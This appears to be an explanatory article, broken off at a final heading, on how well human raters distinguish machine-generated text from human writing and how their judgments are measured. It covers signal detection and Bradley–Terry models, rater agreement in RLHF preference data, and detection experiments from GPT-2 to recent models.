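# How human raters lose the ability to tell outputs apart as generated text approaches human quality

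## What raters are asked to judge and how their discernment is measured

In human evaluation of generated text, people read what a language model has written and judge it. Developers use these judgments to decide which of two models is better and to train new models. Both uses assume that people can tell outputs apart, which was fairly safe to assume when machine text was clumsy but isn't when the text is close to human quality. How much trouble this causes depends on what raters are asked to judge and how researchers count their answers.

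A fifty-fifty split between two outputs can have several causes, and the split alone doesn't show which one produced it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models with human judgments, gives two possible replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One bluntly says that the user will be fine and should practise the slides a few times, get some sleep and "stop overthinking it". The other opens with "That sounds really stressful", suggests one quick practice run, and gives the user permission to rest. The advice is much the same in both, so a rater who looks only at the advice may see no reason to prefer either and pick at random. Two other raters may both notice the difference in tone, but one likes the bluntness and the other finds it cold, so their votes cancel. If one reply had contained a subtle error, such as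 a wrong dose of some remedy for nerves, a hurried rater might have missed it.

What is at stake is the discriminative power of the judgments: how reliably they separate texts that differ in origin or quality.

### Three rating tasks

In authorship detection, raters judge whether a person or a machine wrote a text. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) gave each participant five passages to rate on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated", then collapsed the scale into two categories for most of their analyses. They hired non-expert raters, people with neither subject expertise nor long practice in reading model output, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed participants a human answer and a machine answer to the same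 question, one after the other, and told them to pick out the human one in half of the trials and the machine one in the other half. Because participants knew that exactly one answer came from a machine, they could not call both human. In both studies the researchers knew the source of each text, so they could mark each response right or wrong.

When a rater scores a single text for quality, there is no such answer key. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed two collections of judgments on chatbot answers. In one of them, HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5 for overall helpfulness. A single score is easy to collect, but it combines qualities that a reader might want to judge separately. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that refusing to answer lowered overall scores the most, while factual errors and inconsistencies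 lowered them much less. A fluent answer that contains a false claim can therefore score well.

The third task is pairwise comparison, in which the rater sees two outputs and says which is better or calls a tie. In MultiPref, the other collection that Zhang and colleagues studied, four annotators judged every pair and also marked whether their favourite was slightly or significantly better. A vote for one output is a decisive vote, and the tie rate is the share of judgments with no winner. Scores can be converted into comparisons by treating a gap of one point as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a significant one, but two answers that both score 4 then become a tie, even if the rater would have picked a favourite when made to choose.

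Raters need instructions on what makes one response better than another. Under the guidelines in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators should rank factually correct answers above incorrect ones, search the internet when unsure, and prefer the better-formatted response when the user requested no particular format. How well a rater tells responses apart thus depends partly on effort, since a rater who skips the search is doing an easier and different task.

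### Sensitivity and response bias

The percentage of correct answers in a detection task mixes up how well a reader can tell the texts apart with which way the reader leans when unsure. Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, separates the two. Treat machine text as the signal. The hit rate is then the share of machine texts that the rater calls machine-written, and the false-alarm rate is the share of human texts that the rater wrongly calls machine-written. Sensitivity is

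d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. If a rater says "machine" equally often for both kinds of text, the two terms cancel and d′ is zero. For a rater with no leaning either way, a d′ of 1 corresponds to about 69% correct and a d′ of 2 to about 84%.

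The criterion c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] measures a rater's leaning toward one answer. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), a study of people sorting real images from generated ones, negative values mean a tendency to answer "AI" and positive values a tendency to answer "real".

Take three invented raters who each read 50 human and 50 machine texts.

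| Rater | Human texts called human | Machine texts called machine | All texts correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50% | 0 | 0.84 |
| B | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 70% | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| C | 30 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 70% | 1.10 | −0.29 |

Rater A calls 80% of texts human, whoever wrote them. A is therefore right about 80% of the human texts, the same as rater B and well above rater C, but cannot tell human from generated text at all. B and C are equally good at telling them apart, but B leans toward answering "human" and C toward answering "machine". Such a bias also appears in practice. In the GPT-3 trials run by Clark and colleagues, participants called nearly two thirds of the passages human, and they distinguished the 2020 model's text from human writing no better than chance.

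Published values of d′ depend partly on how researchers correct extreme scores and whether they let raters answer "not sure". A rater who correctly identifies three machine texts out of three has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite, so researchers adjust rates away from 0 and 1. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) adds half a hit and one extra trial, which turns that perfect score into 3.5 out of 4, or 0.875. The same study let participants answer "not sure" and reported those answers separately. Other studies don't offer that option, so raters who are unsure have to guess.

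A d′ can also be negative. Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-4 act as a judge, and when it had to pick out the human answer its d′ was −1.11, because it took the longer answers for human ones and most of those were its own. A negative d′ is still informative, since reversing GPT-4's verdicts would have identified the human answers fairly well.

### Votes, quality gaps and the preference margin

Pairwise votes on quality have no hit rate, because no key records which answer is really better. The usual substitute is the Bradley–Terry model, in which each output has a quality score q and the chance that one output wins depends only on the difference between the scores. With a term for the rater, it reads

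p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(q₁ − q₂))).

Here p is the probability that the rater picks output 1, and β is the rater's sensitivity, or how strongly a difference in quality affects the choice. p is 1/2 for any rater when the outputs have equal scores, and for any pair of outputs when β is zero, which means the rater is guessing. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) estimate a similar coefficient for every rater and allow it to be negative for someone who consistently picks the lower-scoring output. As with GPT-4's negative d′, they make use of these judgments by reversing the labels.

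*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calculates that a rater who labels a pair correctly 90% of the time would label it correctly only 75% of the time if their sensitivity halved.

A poor rater can be modeled as having low sensitivity. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) instead uses a model in which the rater follows the Bradley–Terry model on some comparisons and picks at random on the rest. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats both as possible descriptions of how committed an annotator is. A rater who pays attention in five comparisons out of eight and guesses at random in the other three drops from 90% to 75% on the pair above, just as the half-sensitive rater does. But on an obvious pair that an attentive rater gets right 99.9% of the time, the half-sensitive rater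 is still right 97% of the time, and the rater who sometimes guesses only 81%. Mistakes on obvious pairs therefore point to inattention, whereas a rater who does well on obvious pairs and poorly on close ones probably cannot see small differences. Researchers who collect votes only on close pairs have little hope of telling the two kinds of rater apart.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, measures the strength of a result by the preference margin, δ = p − 1/2, where p is the win probability among decisive votes, with ties excluded. If 100 people compare two answers, and 33 prefer the first, 27 prefer the second and 40 call a tie, then p is 33/60 = 0.55, the margin is 0.05 and the tie rate is 40%. A split of 55 to 45 without ties has the same margin but is hardly the same result, which is a reason to report the tie rate as well. Two outputs, or two models, with a margin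 near zero are a close pair.

In this formula, p depends only on the product of β and the quality gap. A gap of 2 judged with β = 0.5 and a gap of 1 judged with β = 1 both give p = 0.73, so votes on that pair cannot distinguish the two cases, however many are collected. Likewise, a margin near zero may mean that the outputs are equally good or that the raters are insensitive. Lee stresses that an inconclusive comparison is not evidence that two models are equivalent, since there may have been too few votes.

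### Agreement between raters

When there is no answer key, researchers often use inter-rater agreement, which is how often raters give the same judgment on the same item. The raw percentage misleads for much the same reason that accuracy does. If two copies of rater A judge the same texts independently, both will say "human" 64% of the time and both will say "machine" 4% of the time, so they agree on 68% of the texts without either having detected anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here kappa is (0.68 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0, while perfect agreement would give 1. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement and can handle more than two raters, missing answers and ordered scales.

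Agreement between raters on preference data is low after correcting for chance. Zhang and colleagues report 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, using a version of kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Disagreement measured this way was only about 27% smaller than chance would have produced for MultiPref, and about 39% smaller for HelpSteer2.

Agreement between raters does not measure their discernment. Raters who share a false belief, for instance that long answers come from machines, will agree with each other and be wrong, while raters with firm but opposite tastes will disagree even though none of them is guessing.

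### How votes train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses these votes to train a language model. According to Lambert, developers first train the model to follow users' requests, then collect human preferences to train a reward model, which scores outputs, and finally adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. The reward model usually learns by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes. Comparisons are useful because, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still know which of two answers is safer or more accurate. He adds that the labels may become noisy when the two answers are too similar. Similar pairs are common because developers often draw both answers from the same model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application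 of RLHF, did this and noted that pairs of similar outputs, which made up much of its training data, had no unambiguous right answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the procedure assumes that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling the votes recovers the true signal.

### Three causes of a chance-level result

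A d′ or preference margin near zero can arise because the texts do not differ (an absent difference), because raters miss the difference (a missed difference), or because raters see the difference but disagree about which text is better (a disputed difference).

The strongest of the three claims is that there is no difference. Zhao and colleagues describe this, for authorship, as a failure of encoding, in which human and machine texts overlap so completely that no reader, however skilled, could beat chance. Human raters' failure to tell the texts apart cannot establish this, so someone has to look for a difference by other means.

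The researchers trained simple statistical classifiers on a dozen features of the text, such as length, typing errors and punctuation. The classifiers separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98.3% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5%. Human readers did far worse with GPT-5 than with GPT-4. Their d′ fell from 1.36 to 0.77 when they had to pick out the machine answer, and from 1.10 to 0.27 when they had to pick out the human one. (With eight judgments per pair in each task, the highest possible d′ is about 2.6.) The texts had become somewhat more alike, but they still differed in ways that revealed a great deal about their origin, and most of the readers' decline came from missing those differences. The answers were short replies to questions about eight little stories, so the exact figures may not carry over to essays or news. Some of the differences, such as extra punctuation, also reveal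 a text's origin without making it worse.

Missed differences in quality matter more for training. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) found that individual annotators of medical chatbot answers tended to miss factual errors that an adjudicator later confirmed. Medical experts then reviewed 124 passages from a second medical dataset, all cases where an automated judge had contradicted the original label, and again found errors that the first annotators had missed. Because the passages were chosen for that contradiction, they show that such misses happen elsewhere but not how often they occur across the whole dataset. Raters can also miss a reply's tone. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), at least one crowdworker read a reply as validating or understanding in 48% of the conversations where experts judged it dismissive, a split that never occurred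 between two experts.

Raters who disagree about which output is better may all perceive the difference between them. If half the raters choose the blunt reply with probability 0.9 and the other half choose it with probability 0.1, the pooled p is 0.5 and the margin is zero, although each rater is highly predictable. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In the samples they read, factors such as length, complexity or a vague request played a part in over 75% of the disagreements, and outright errors in far fewer. In one pair, the user had asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and one answer was 356 words long and the other 53. It is hard to say that either group of raters got this wrong. A negative β can produce the same pattern mathematically, but the method of Hosseini and colleagues needs a reliable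 majority to identify the reversed raters, and on a matter of taste neither side is reversed.

Other papers classify disagreement slightly differently. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls it noise when it comes from lapses of attention or unclear guidelines, and signal when the task itself makes people draw on their beliefs and experience. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces it to the data, the task or the annotator, and notes that these interact. The task belongs in its own category because some apparent disputes are about what the question means. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Better instructions might resolve that kind of dispute but would do little about a real difference in taste.

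Showing raters the same item twice partly tests whether they are guessing. Those who guess will often change their answer, while those with a settled taste will mostly repeat it. But a rater who misses a factual error and always picks the longer answer is also consistent, so detecting a missed difference requires an outside check, such as an expert, a search or a classifier. Ghafouri and colleagues also describe raters who can read both answers well enough but have no preference, and answer only because the form requires it. These raters don't fit neatly into any of the three causes. In the Bradley–Terry formula, they have a β of zero, the same as raters who see no difference.

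## Early experiments on telling GPT-2 and GPT-3 text from human writing

In 2019, untrained readers could still tell some machine text from human writing moderately well. In *Judge the Judges*, Gârbacea, Carton and colleagues (2019) mixed real Amazon reviews of books, electronics and films with fakes from twelve text generators, and hired 900 people on Mechanical Turk to tell them apart. The generators all dated from before 2018, so they did not include GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019. Each person read ten real and ten fake reviews, and five people judged each of the 3,600 reviews. The raters were right 66.6% of the time.

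That average combines 79% accuracy on human reviews with only 54% on machine reviews, which gives a d′ of about 0.91 and a clear bias toward answering "human" (c is about 0.35). Taking a majority vote of the five judges raised overall accuracy to 72.6%, but most of the gain came on human reviews, where accuracy rose to 88%, compared with 57% on machine reviews. Pooling votes cancels out individual errors, but it can't correct a bias that most of the judges share.

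Gârbacea and colleagues also trained classifiers on the same task, and the best of these beat the human judges on single reviews. But generators that often fooled the classifiers tended to fool people less, and vice versa. This was clearest for generators trained partly to defeat a classifier, whose reviews fooled classifiers but were easy for people to spot. The researchers attributed the difference to what each kind of judge had seen. A classifier trained on thousands of fakes from every generator can use the similarities among a generator's reviews to detect them. Someone reading one review at a time can't notice these similarities, and probably just asks whether the review sounds like others they have read online.

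In an optional comment box, readers said they had looked for bad grammar, odd wording, repeated phrases and contradictions. They also distrusted reviews that were too formal, too vague or short on emotion. (Some of the "genuine" reviews may themselves have come from bots, as the researchers point out, in which case a few of the readers' mistakes were not mistakes.)

### GPT-2 and the rules for picking words

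Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, found a similar opposition between people and classifiers in detecting GPT-2 text and traced it to how the words are chosen.

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a vocabulary of about 50,000, and a separate rule picks one. The simplest rule is to draw a token at random in proportion to its probability. But tens of thousands of tokens are each very unlikely, and together they have a fair chance of coming up. If the least likely tokens share 4% of the probability at each step, a passage of 192 tokens will contain about eight of them, and any one can make a sentence stop making sense.

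Developers therefore cut off this tail. In top-k sampling, the model samples only from the k most likely tokens, and Ippolito and colleagues set k to 40. In nucleus sampling, it samples from the most likely tokens up to a fixed combined probability, here 96%, so the list is longer when more continuations are plausible.

The researchers generated passages with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and trained classifiers to tell these passages from ordinary web text. The strongest classifier was a fine-tuned version of BERT, another language model. A much simpler one only counted how often each token appeared. Human raters judged passages of the same kind.

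| How GPT-2's words were picked | BERT classifier | Token counts only | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the 40 likeliest tokens | 88% | 79% | 64% |
| From the likeliest 96% of probability | 81% | 60% | 77% |
| From the whole vocabulary | 79% | 59% | 71% |

The top-40 text was the hardest for people to detect and the easiest for the classifiers. Limiting the choice to 40 tokens removes most of the strange choices that readers notice, but it also removes the rare words that human writers sometimes use, leaving an excess of common ones. At the first step of generation, 500 tokens accounted for 80% of the probability under top-k sampling, compared with at least 1,100 for human text and the other two methods. Even the classifier that only counted tokens could use this excess to detect the generated text, but a person reading a single passage could not, because nothing in it looks wrong.

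The human scores for the other two methods are harder to interpret. Readers did six points better on nucleus samples than on text sampled from the whole vocabulary, which should have been the easiest to detect if every unlikely word helped them. Ippolito and colleagues treat the two as equally difficult. The six-point difference could well be chance, since there were fewer than 90 judgments of machine passages for each method.

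These results are an example of what the previous section called a missed difference. Of the three, top-40 text was the closest to human writing by the readers' scores and the furthest from it by the classifiers' scores. A developer who adjusted the sampling rule until raters failed would only have shifted the differences between human and machine text to features that people don't check.

Classifiers could also fail on text sampled differently from their training data. The one trained on top-40 text scored only 44% on text drawn from the whole vocabulary, which is worse than chance. Detectors still had this problem in 2025. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) tested 37 sampling configurations and found that changing the penalty on repeated words was enough to take leading detectors from near-perfect performance to complete failure.

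### Who the human raters were

The human scores in the table come from university students. Ippolito and colleagues first gave the task to Mechanical Turk workers, whose accuracy stayed around 50% even on the longest passages. More than 70% of the workers' "definitely" answers were for "human", although GPT-2 wrote half the passages. The researchers then took a group of students through ten examples before giving them the same task. The students reached 71.4% accuracy on passages of 192 tokens, and their "definitely" answers were split almost evenly between human and machine.

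The ten examples may not account for the whole improvement, because the students may also have been more careful than the crowdworkers. One question in ten was a disguised attention check that told raters which answer to give, and the students passed 92% of these, compared with 83% for the crowdworkers. Accuracy also varied widely among the students. Of the six who judged at least 40 passages, the least accurate was right 58% of the time and the most accurate 85%. Two randomly chosen raters agreed on only 59% of passages.

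Raters saw each passage grow from 16 tokens to 192 and could change their answer at every step. Their accuracy improved as they read more. At first, most guessed that the passage was "possibly" human, and they generally needed more text to settle on "machine" than on "human". Useful clues were often in the content. For example, raters correctly identified a passage as machine-written when it called Atlanta the information hub of the nation's capital. The human passages they mistook for machine text often contained stray formatting from a web page.

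The crowdworkers' 50% suggests that at least one group of non-expert raters already couldn't recognise GPT-2 text, which complicates the usual account that people lost this ability with GPT-3. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) had likewise reported that untrained readers detected only 54% of fake text. The tool it introduced colours each word by how likely that word was according to a language model. With its help, readers detected 72%, so the text had contained evidence that they missed unaided.

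### The news test in the GPT-3 paper

OpenAI's researchers ran a detection test in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. They took 25 headlines and their subtitles from newser.com and had eight versions of the model, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, write an article of about 200 words for each. They placed three real articles before each headline to show the model what a news story looks like. From five attempts, a program picked the one closest in length to the real article, so no one could hand-pick the most convincing.

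Around 80 people in the United States took the quiz for each version. Each participant read 25 articles, about half of them real. The researchers made two forms of each quiz, and a headline that appeared with its real article in one form appeared with a generated article in the other. Participants chose from five answers, ranging from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle. The accuracy figures exclude the "I don't know" answers. Another group read articles from a deliberately bad model, to check whether participants were making an effort.

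| Model | Accuracy | 95% interval | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately bad model | 86% | 83–90% | 3.6% |
| 125 million parameters | 76% | 72–80% | 4.9% |
| 350 million | 61% | 58–65% | 6.0% |
| 760 million | 68% | 64–72% | 8.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 62% | 59–65% | 7.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 62% | 58–65% | 7.1% |
| 6.7 billion | 60% | 56–63% | 6.2% |
| 13 billion | 55% | 52–58% | 7.1% |
| 175 billion | 52% | 49–54% | 7.8% |

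Accuracy falls as the models grow, though not steadily. Readers did better with the 760-million-parameter model than with the one half its size, perhaps because different people took each quiz. For the largest model, the confidence interval includes 50%, so there is no good evidence that readers could tell its articles from real ones. The interval is also narrow, so it is unlikely that the test missed much ability. However, it accounts for differences between participants but not between articles, so another 25 headlines might have given a somewhat different figure.

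Carelessness does not explain the decline well. Participants caught the deliberately bad model 86% of the time, and they spent longer on each article as the models got larger, even though their accuracy fell.

Results for single articles reveal more than the average. Readers identified one GPT-3 article, on a planned split in the United Methodist Church, as machine-written only 12% of the time. That is well below what random guessing would produce, so something about the article convinced nearly everyone that a person had written it. Yet the article contains the false claim that about a tenth of the denomination left in 1968 to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church. That church actually merged with the Methodists that year to create the denomination. Readers who knew some church history could have caught the error, but the others couldn't check because the instructions told them not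 to look anything up.

The rule against searching online was reasonable, since a search for the headline would have turned up the original article. But it meant participants had to rely on memory to spot factual errors, which may have been their best clue. The researchers list such errors as a sign of machine text because the model had no access to the events behind the headlines. The other signs they list, such as repetition, non sequiturs and unusual phrasing, were often too subtle for readers to notice.

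Because Ippolito and colleagues had found that people improve as they read more, the researchers also tried longer articles. They used 12 Reuters world news stories, averaging 569 words, and GPT-3 versions averaging 498. To encourage close reading, they added comprehension questions and revealed each article in three stages. Accuracy on the GPT-3 quiz was again 52%, compared with 88% on a quiz using the deliberately bad model, and "I don't know" answers rose to 10.6%. More text doesn't seem to help much when readers can't tell which parts are wrong. Near-chance accuracy is still the standard summary of such experiments, and *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), a study of generated news, describes it as the consistent finding.

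### Stories, news and recipes

The GPT-3 paper tested one genre, and its 52% is hard to compare with the students' 71.4% for GPT-2 because the set-ups differed. Clark and colleagues tested both models in the same way. They divided 780 Mechanical Turk workers into six groups of 130, one for each combination of model (GPT-2 XL or the largest GPT-3) and genre (stories, news or recipes). Each worker rated five texts on the four-point scale described in the previous section, for a total of 3,900 judgments.

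For each genre, the researchers collected 50 human texts and generated 50 with each model. The human stories came from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts, and all began with "Once upon a time". The news came from local American papers, and the models continued from a real headline and first sentence. For recipes, the models were given the title and ingredient list. Every prompt began with three human examples of the genre.

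Workers correctly identified whether a person or a model had written a text 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2, which is clearly above chance, and 49.9% of the time when it was GPT-3, which is almost exactly chance.

The published figures are also detailed enough to estimate d′. Take the GPT-2 stories. Workers caught 56% of the machine-written ones, so the hit rate is 0.56. They answered "human" 55.23% of the time overall and therefore "machine" 44.77% of the time. If half the texts were machine-written, 0.4477 is the average of the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and the false-alarm rate must be

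2 × 0.4477 − 0.56 ≈ 0.335.

This gives d′ = z(0.56) − z(0.335) ≈ 0.15 + 0.43 = 0.58. For the GPT-3 stories, the hit rate is 0.36 and "human" answers make up 62.15%, so the false-alarm rate is 2 × 0.3785 − 0.36 ≈ 0.397 and d′ = z(0.36) − z(0.397) ≈ −0.36 + 0.26 = −0.10. Workers were slightly more likely to say "machine" about a human story than about a GPT-3 story. Each estimate rests on 650 judgments and has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so the negative value is not good evidence that workers did worse than chance, but the drop from 0.58 is much too large to be noise.

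The same calculation for the other genres fills in the d′ column below.

| Model and genre | Accuracy | Machine texts caught | "Human" answers | d′ | Krippendorff's alpha | "Definitely" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, stories | 62% | 56% | 55% | 0.58 | 0.10 | 52% |
| GPT-2, news | 57% | 47% | 60% | 0.39 | 0.09 | 51% |
| GPT-2, recipes | 55% | 40% | 65% | 0.28 | 0.03 | 50% |
| GPT-3, stories | 48% | 36% | 62% | −0.10 | 0.03 | 48% |
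| GPT-3, news | 51% | 37% | 66% | 0.14 | 0.05 | 52% |
| GPT-3, recipes | 50% | 34% | 66% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 51% |

Even with GPT-2, raters identified recipes with only 55% accuracy, which was not significantly better than chance. A recipe has to use the listed ingredients and produce the named dish, which leaves a writer little room to be recognisably human or strange. Stories leave the most room, and accuracy on them fell the most between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

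Workers' confidence barely differed between GPT-2 and GPT-3. For both models, about half of all answers were "definitely" human or "definitely" machine, so workers who performed at chance were as confident as those who had some ability to tell the texts apart. A researcher who used confidence to judge the quality of the data would have missed the problem.

Agreement among the workers was close to zero, so a single false clue cannot have misled them all. They seem to have followed different clues or no clues at all.

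The GPT-3 figures may understate how well people can detect generated text. Clark and colleagues cut every text at the end of a sentence soon after the hundredth word, which left little room for a plot to wander or an article to contradict itself. The 500-word news test suggests that longer news articles would not have helped these readers, but nobody had tested longer stories or recipes. Readers were also paid only $1.25 to judge five texts and write five explanations, which covers about seven and a half minutes at the researchers' target rate of $10 an hour.

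They also rejected many participants, mostly because their explanations were vague, copied from the text or at odds with their ratings. Across this study and a follow-up on three short training methods, they rejected 445 people, or 18.6% of participants. The published figures therefore cover only workers who passed at least a basic check on effort, and the results would presumably have been worse without it.

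The human texts were also a problem because nobody had screened the Reddit stories for quality. A worker who expected good prose from people and clumsy prose from machines would have misjudged both. The sampling method may also have mattered. Both models generated text at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely words, and Ippolito and colleagues argue that this makes generated text harder for people to recognise.

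Other readers might also have done better. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) describes an earlier experiment by Karpinska and colleagues in which people rated the quality of human stories and GPT-2 stories separately. Crowdworkers showed no preference for the human stories, but English teachers clearly preferred them. Rating quality is a different task from identifying whether a person or a model wrote a text, but the result makes it doubtful that crowdworkers' failure at that task applies to all readers.

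### What readers thought gave a machine away

Clark and colleagues asked raters to explain each rating. To see what raters had relied on, the researchers labelled 150 explanations from the GPT-3 groups, with two researchers labelling each one. About 47% of the labels concerned form, such as grammar, spelling and style. Another 25% concerned content, such as whether the text was accurate, consistent or sensible. The remaining 28% concerned beliefs about what a machine can or cannot write.

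Spelling, grammar and punctuation came up most often, in 45 of the 150 comments. These were poor clues by 2020, since GPT-3 wrote fluent English and picked up the style of a genre from a few examples. Readers were also divided over whether a grammatical error pointed to a human writer or a machine, and just as divided over formal language.

Many of the raters' beliefs about machines were out of date. One worker decided that a text was human because it was about love, "which robots know nothing about". Another reasoned that an article with quotations must be human because AI can't interview people, apparently without considering that a model can invent quotations. GPT-3 wrote a story about a pirate who would rather be at home with his wife and son, and a reader thought a machine wouldn't understand such a wish. People who think this way will call almost any competent text human, which fits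 the leaning toward "human" in the table.

The comments are an imperfect record of how people decided. Only those who chose "definitely human-written" had to say why. Everyone else had to say what they would change to make the text seem more human. That question encourages corrections to spelling and wording, so it may have inflated the share of comments on form.

A small pilot study is consistent with the comments, though. Its 22 Mechanical Turk workers and 11 graduate students in language technology judged stories by people, GPT-2 and GPT-3. The workers mentioned grammar and spelling far more often than the students, who were more likely to write about repetition, factual accuracy and common sense. The most accurate judges paid attention to things like repetition and seldom mentioned style.

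## How well readers recognise machine text from current models

Detection experiments multiplied after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they now cover restaurant reviews, radiology reports, medical school applications and live conversation. In most of them, ordinary readers still score close to chance, and many professionals do no better. But a few groups can clearly tell machine text from human text, and in some conversation experiments judges score much worse than chance because they usually pick the machine as the human.

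### Thirty studies from 2025 and 2026

Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies in which people tried to tell machine-made content from human work. Twenty-one used writing, at least in part, and the rest used images or voices. Seventeen of the 30 concluded that participants could not reliably tell the difference, six concluded that they could, and seven drew no explicit conclusion.

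Those verdicts depend heavily on the number of raters. Seven of the 21 studies of writing had eight raters or fewer, and the largest had 600. The table lists some of these studies, with the accuracy each would have needed to rule out guessing under Ramos's method.

| Who judged | What they read | Number of raters | Accuracy | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian-speaking adults | Narrative texts | 576 | 66% | 54% |
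| Online consumers | Restaurant reviews | 151 | 53% | 58% |
| University lecturers | Excerpts from academic writing | 63 | 57% on machine texts, 64% on human texts | 62% |
| Student teachers | School essays | 60 | 50% | 63% |
| Journal reviewers in oral surgery | Manuscripts of about 2,500 words | 20 | 54% | 72% |
| Medical school admissions readers | Personal statements | 17 | 56% | 74% |
| Runners and coaches | Half-marathon training plans | 6 | 67% | 90% |
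| Assessors for a physical therapy course | Personal statements | 2 | 97% and 99% | Out of reach |

Ramos calculates a 95% interval for each result, using the number of raters, n, as the sample size. The interval excludes 50% only when accuracy is above 0.5 + 0.98/√n. By this standard, the Hungarian readers' 66% is good evidence of detection, but the runners and coaches' 67% is not. With two raters, even a perfect score gives an interval from 34% to 100%.

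Counting raters instead of judgments avoids making the results look more certain than they are, because one person's judgments are not independent of each other. The two physical therapy assessors could clearly recognise the generated statements they read, but a study of two people can't show whether their colleagues could too. Only two of the review's 24 results for text have intervals entirely above 50%, which reflects the small samples as much as readers' ability.

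One of those two results comes from the Hungarian readers, and the other from a small study in which women chatted by text with either a chatbot or an experimenter. Participants who knew beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot were right about their partner 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not know. Perhaps people miss some machine text because they aren't looking for it.

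The lowest figure in the review is 28%, the share of machine translations into Arabic that 20 university instructors of English correctly identified. They could have performed well below chance, or they could have had a strong tendency to answer "human". Distinguishing between these explanations requires the share of human translations they recognised.

Ramos did not systematically record which model wrote the texts, so the review can't show whether newer models are harder to recognise.

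### News from six models

*Can Humans Tell?* had 1,054 participants, more than any study in the review. Participants read fragments of news and used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate whether a machine or a person wrote each fragment, whether it was fake or legitimate, and how well they knew the topic. The generated fragments came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 2 13B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. The researchers checked the generated texts for factual consistency, which removed what may have been readers' best clue in the GPT-3 news test.

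Across 2,318 judgments, readers gave human and machine texts almost the same average source score, on a scale from 0 (machine) to 1 (human). The averages differed by 0.04 standard deviations (Cohen's d, not the d′ of signal detection theory). The averages for the six models were between 0.44 and 0.55, and readers rated texts from the small open models about as human as those from GPT-4o.

The evidence that readers can't tell machine text from human writing is weaker than the number of judgments suggests, because about 98% of the fragments were machine-written. If the judgments split the same way, only about 46 of them concerned human writing, and the study could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. The published counts also conflict, because the stated minimum of five fragments per participant would make at least 5,270 judgments, more than twice the reported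 total. The comparison between models is better supported, with several hundred judgments for each, but it only shows that readers treated the models alike.

Accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 fragments and fell after about 30, when participants increasingly answered "fake". The researchers attributed the decline to mental fatigue, which would matter for paid raters who work through long batches. However, three quarters of the participants saw 22 fragments or fewer, so only a minority contributed to the data on the decline. The early improvement is also hard to interpret, because when nearly all the fragments are machine-written, simply answering "machine" more often raises accuracy. Participants who called themselves familiar with fake news were also more accurate (a correlation of 0.35), but they may just have been more suspicious.

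Studies of fake news often test only whether readers believe an article, so separate sliders for source and truth are useful. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025) asked 89 people to rate ten true articles about South Africa and ten false versions by GPT-4o, from 1 for "definitely fake" to 5 for "definitely true". The published error scores imply average ratings of 3.41 for the true articles and 3.49 for the false ones among South African readers, and 2.92 and 3.19 among readers from other countries. Both groups therefore found the false versions slightly more credible, but the ratings don't measure whether anyone recognised machine writing, because someone can suspect that a model wrote an article and still believe it.

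### Admissions officers and researchers

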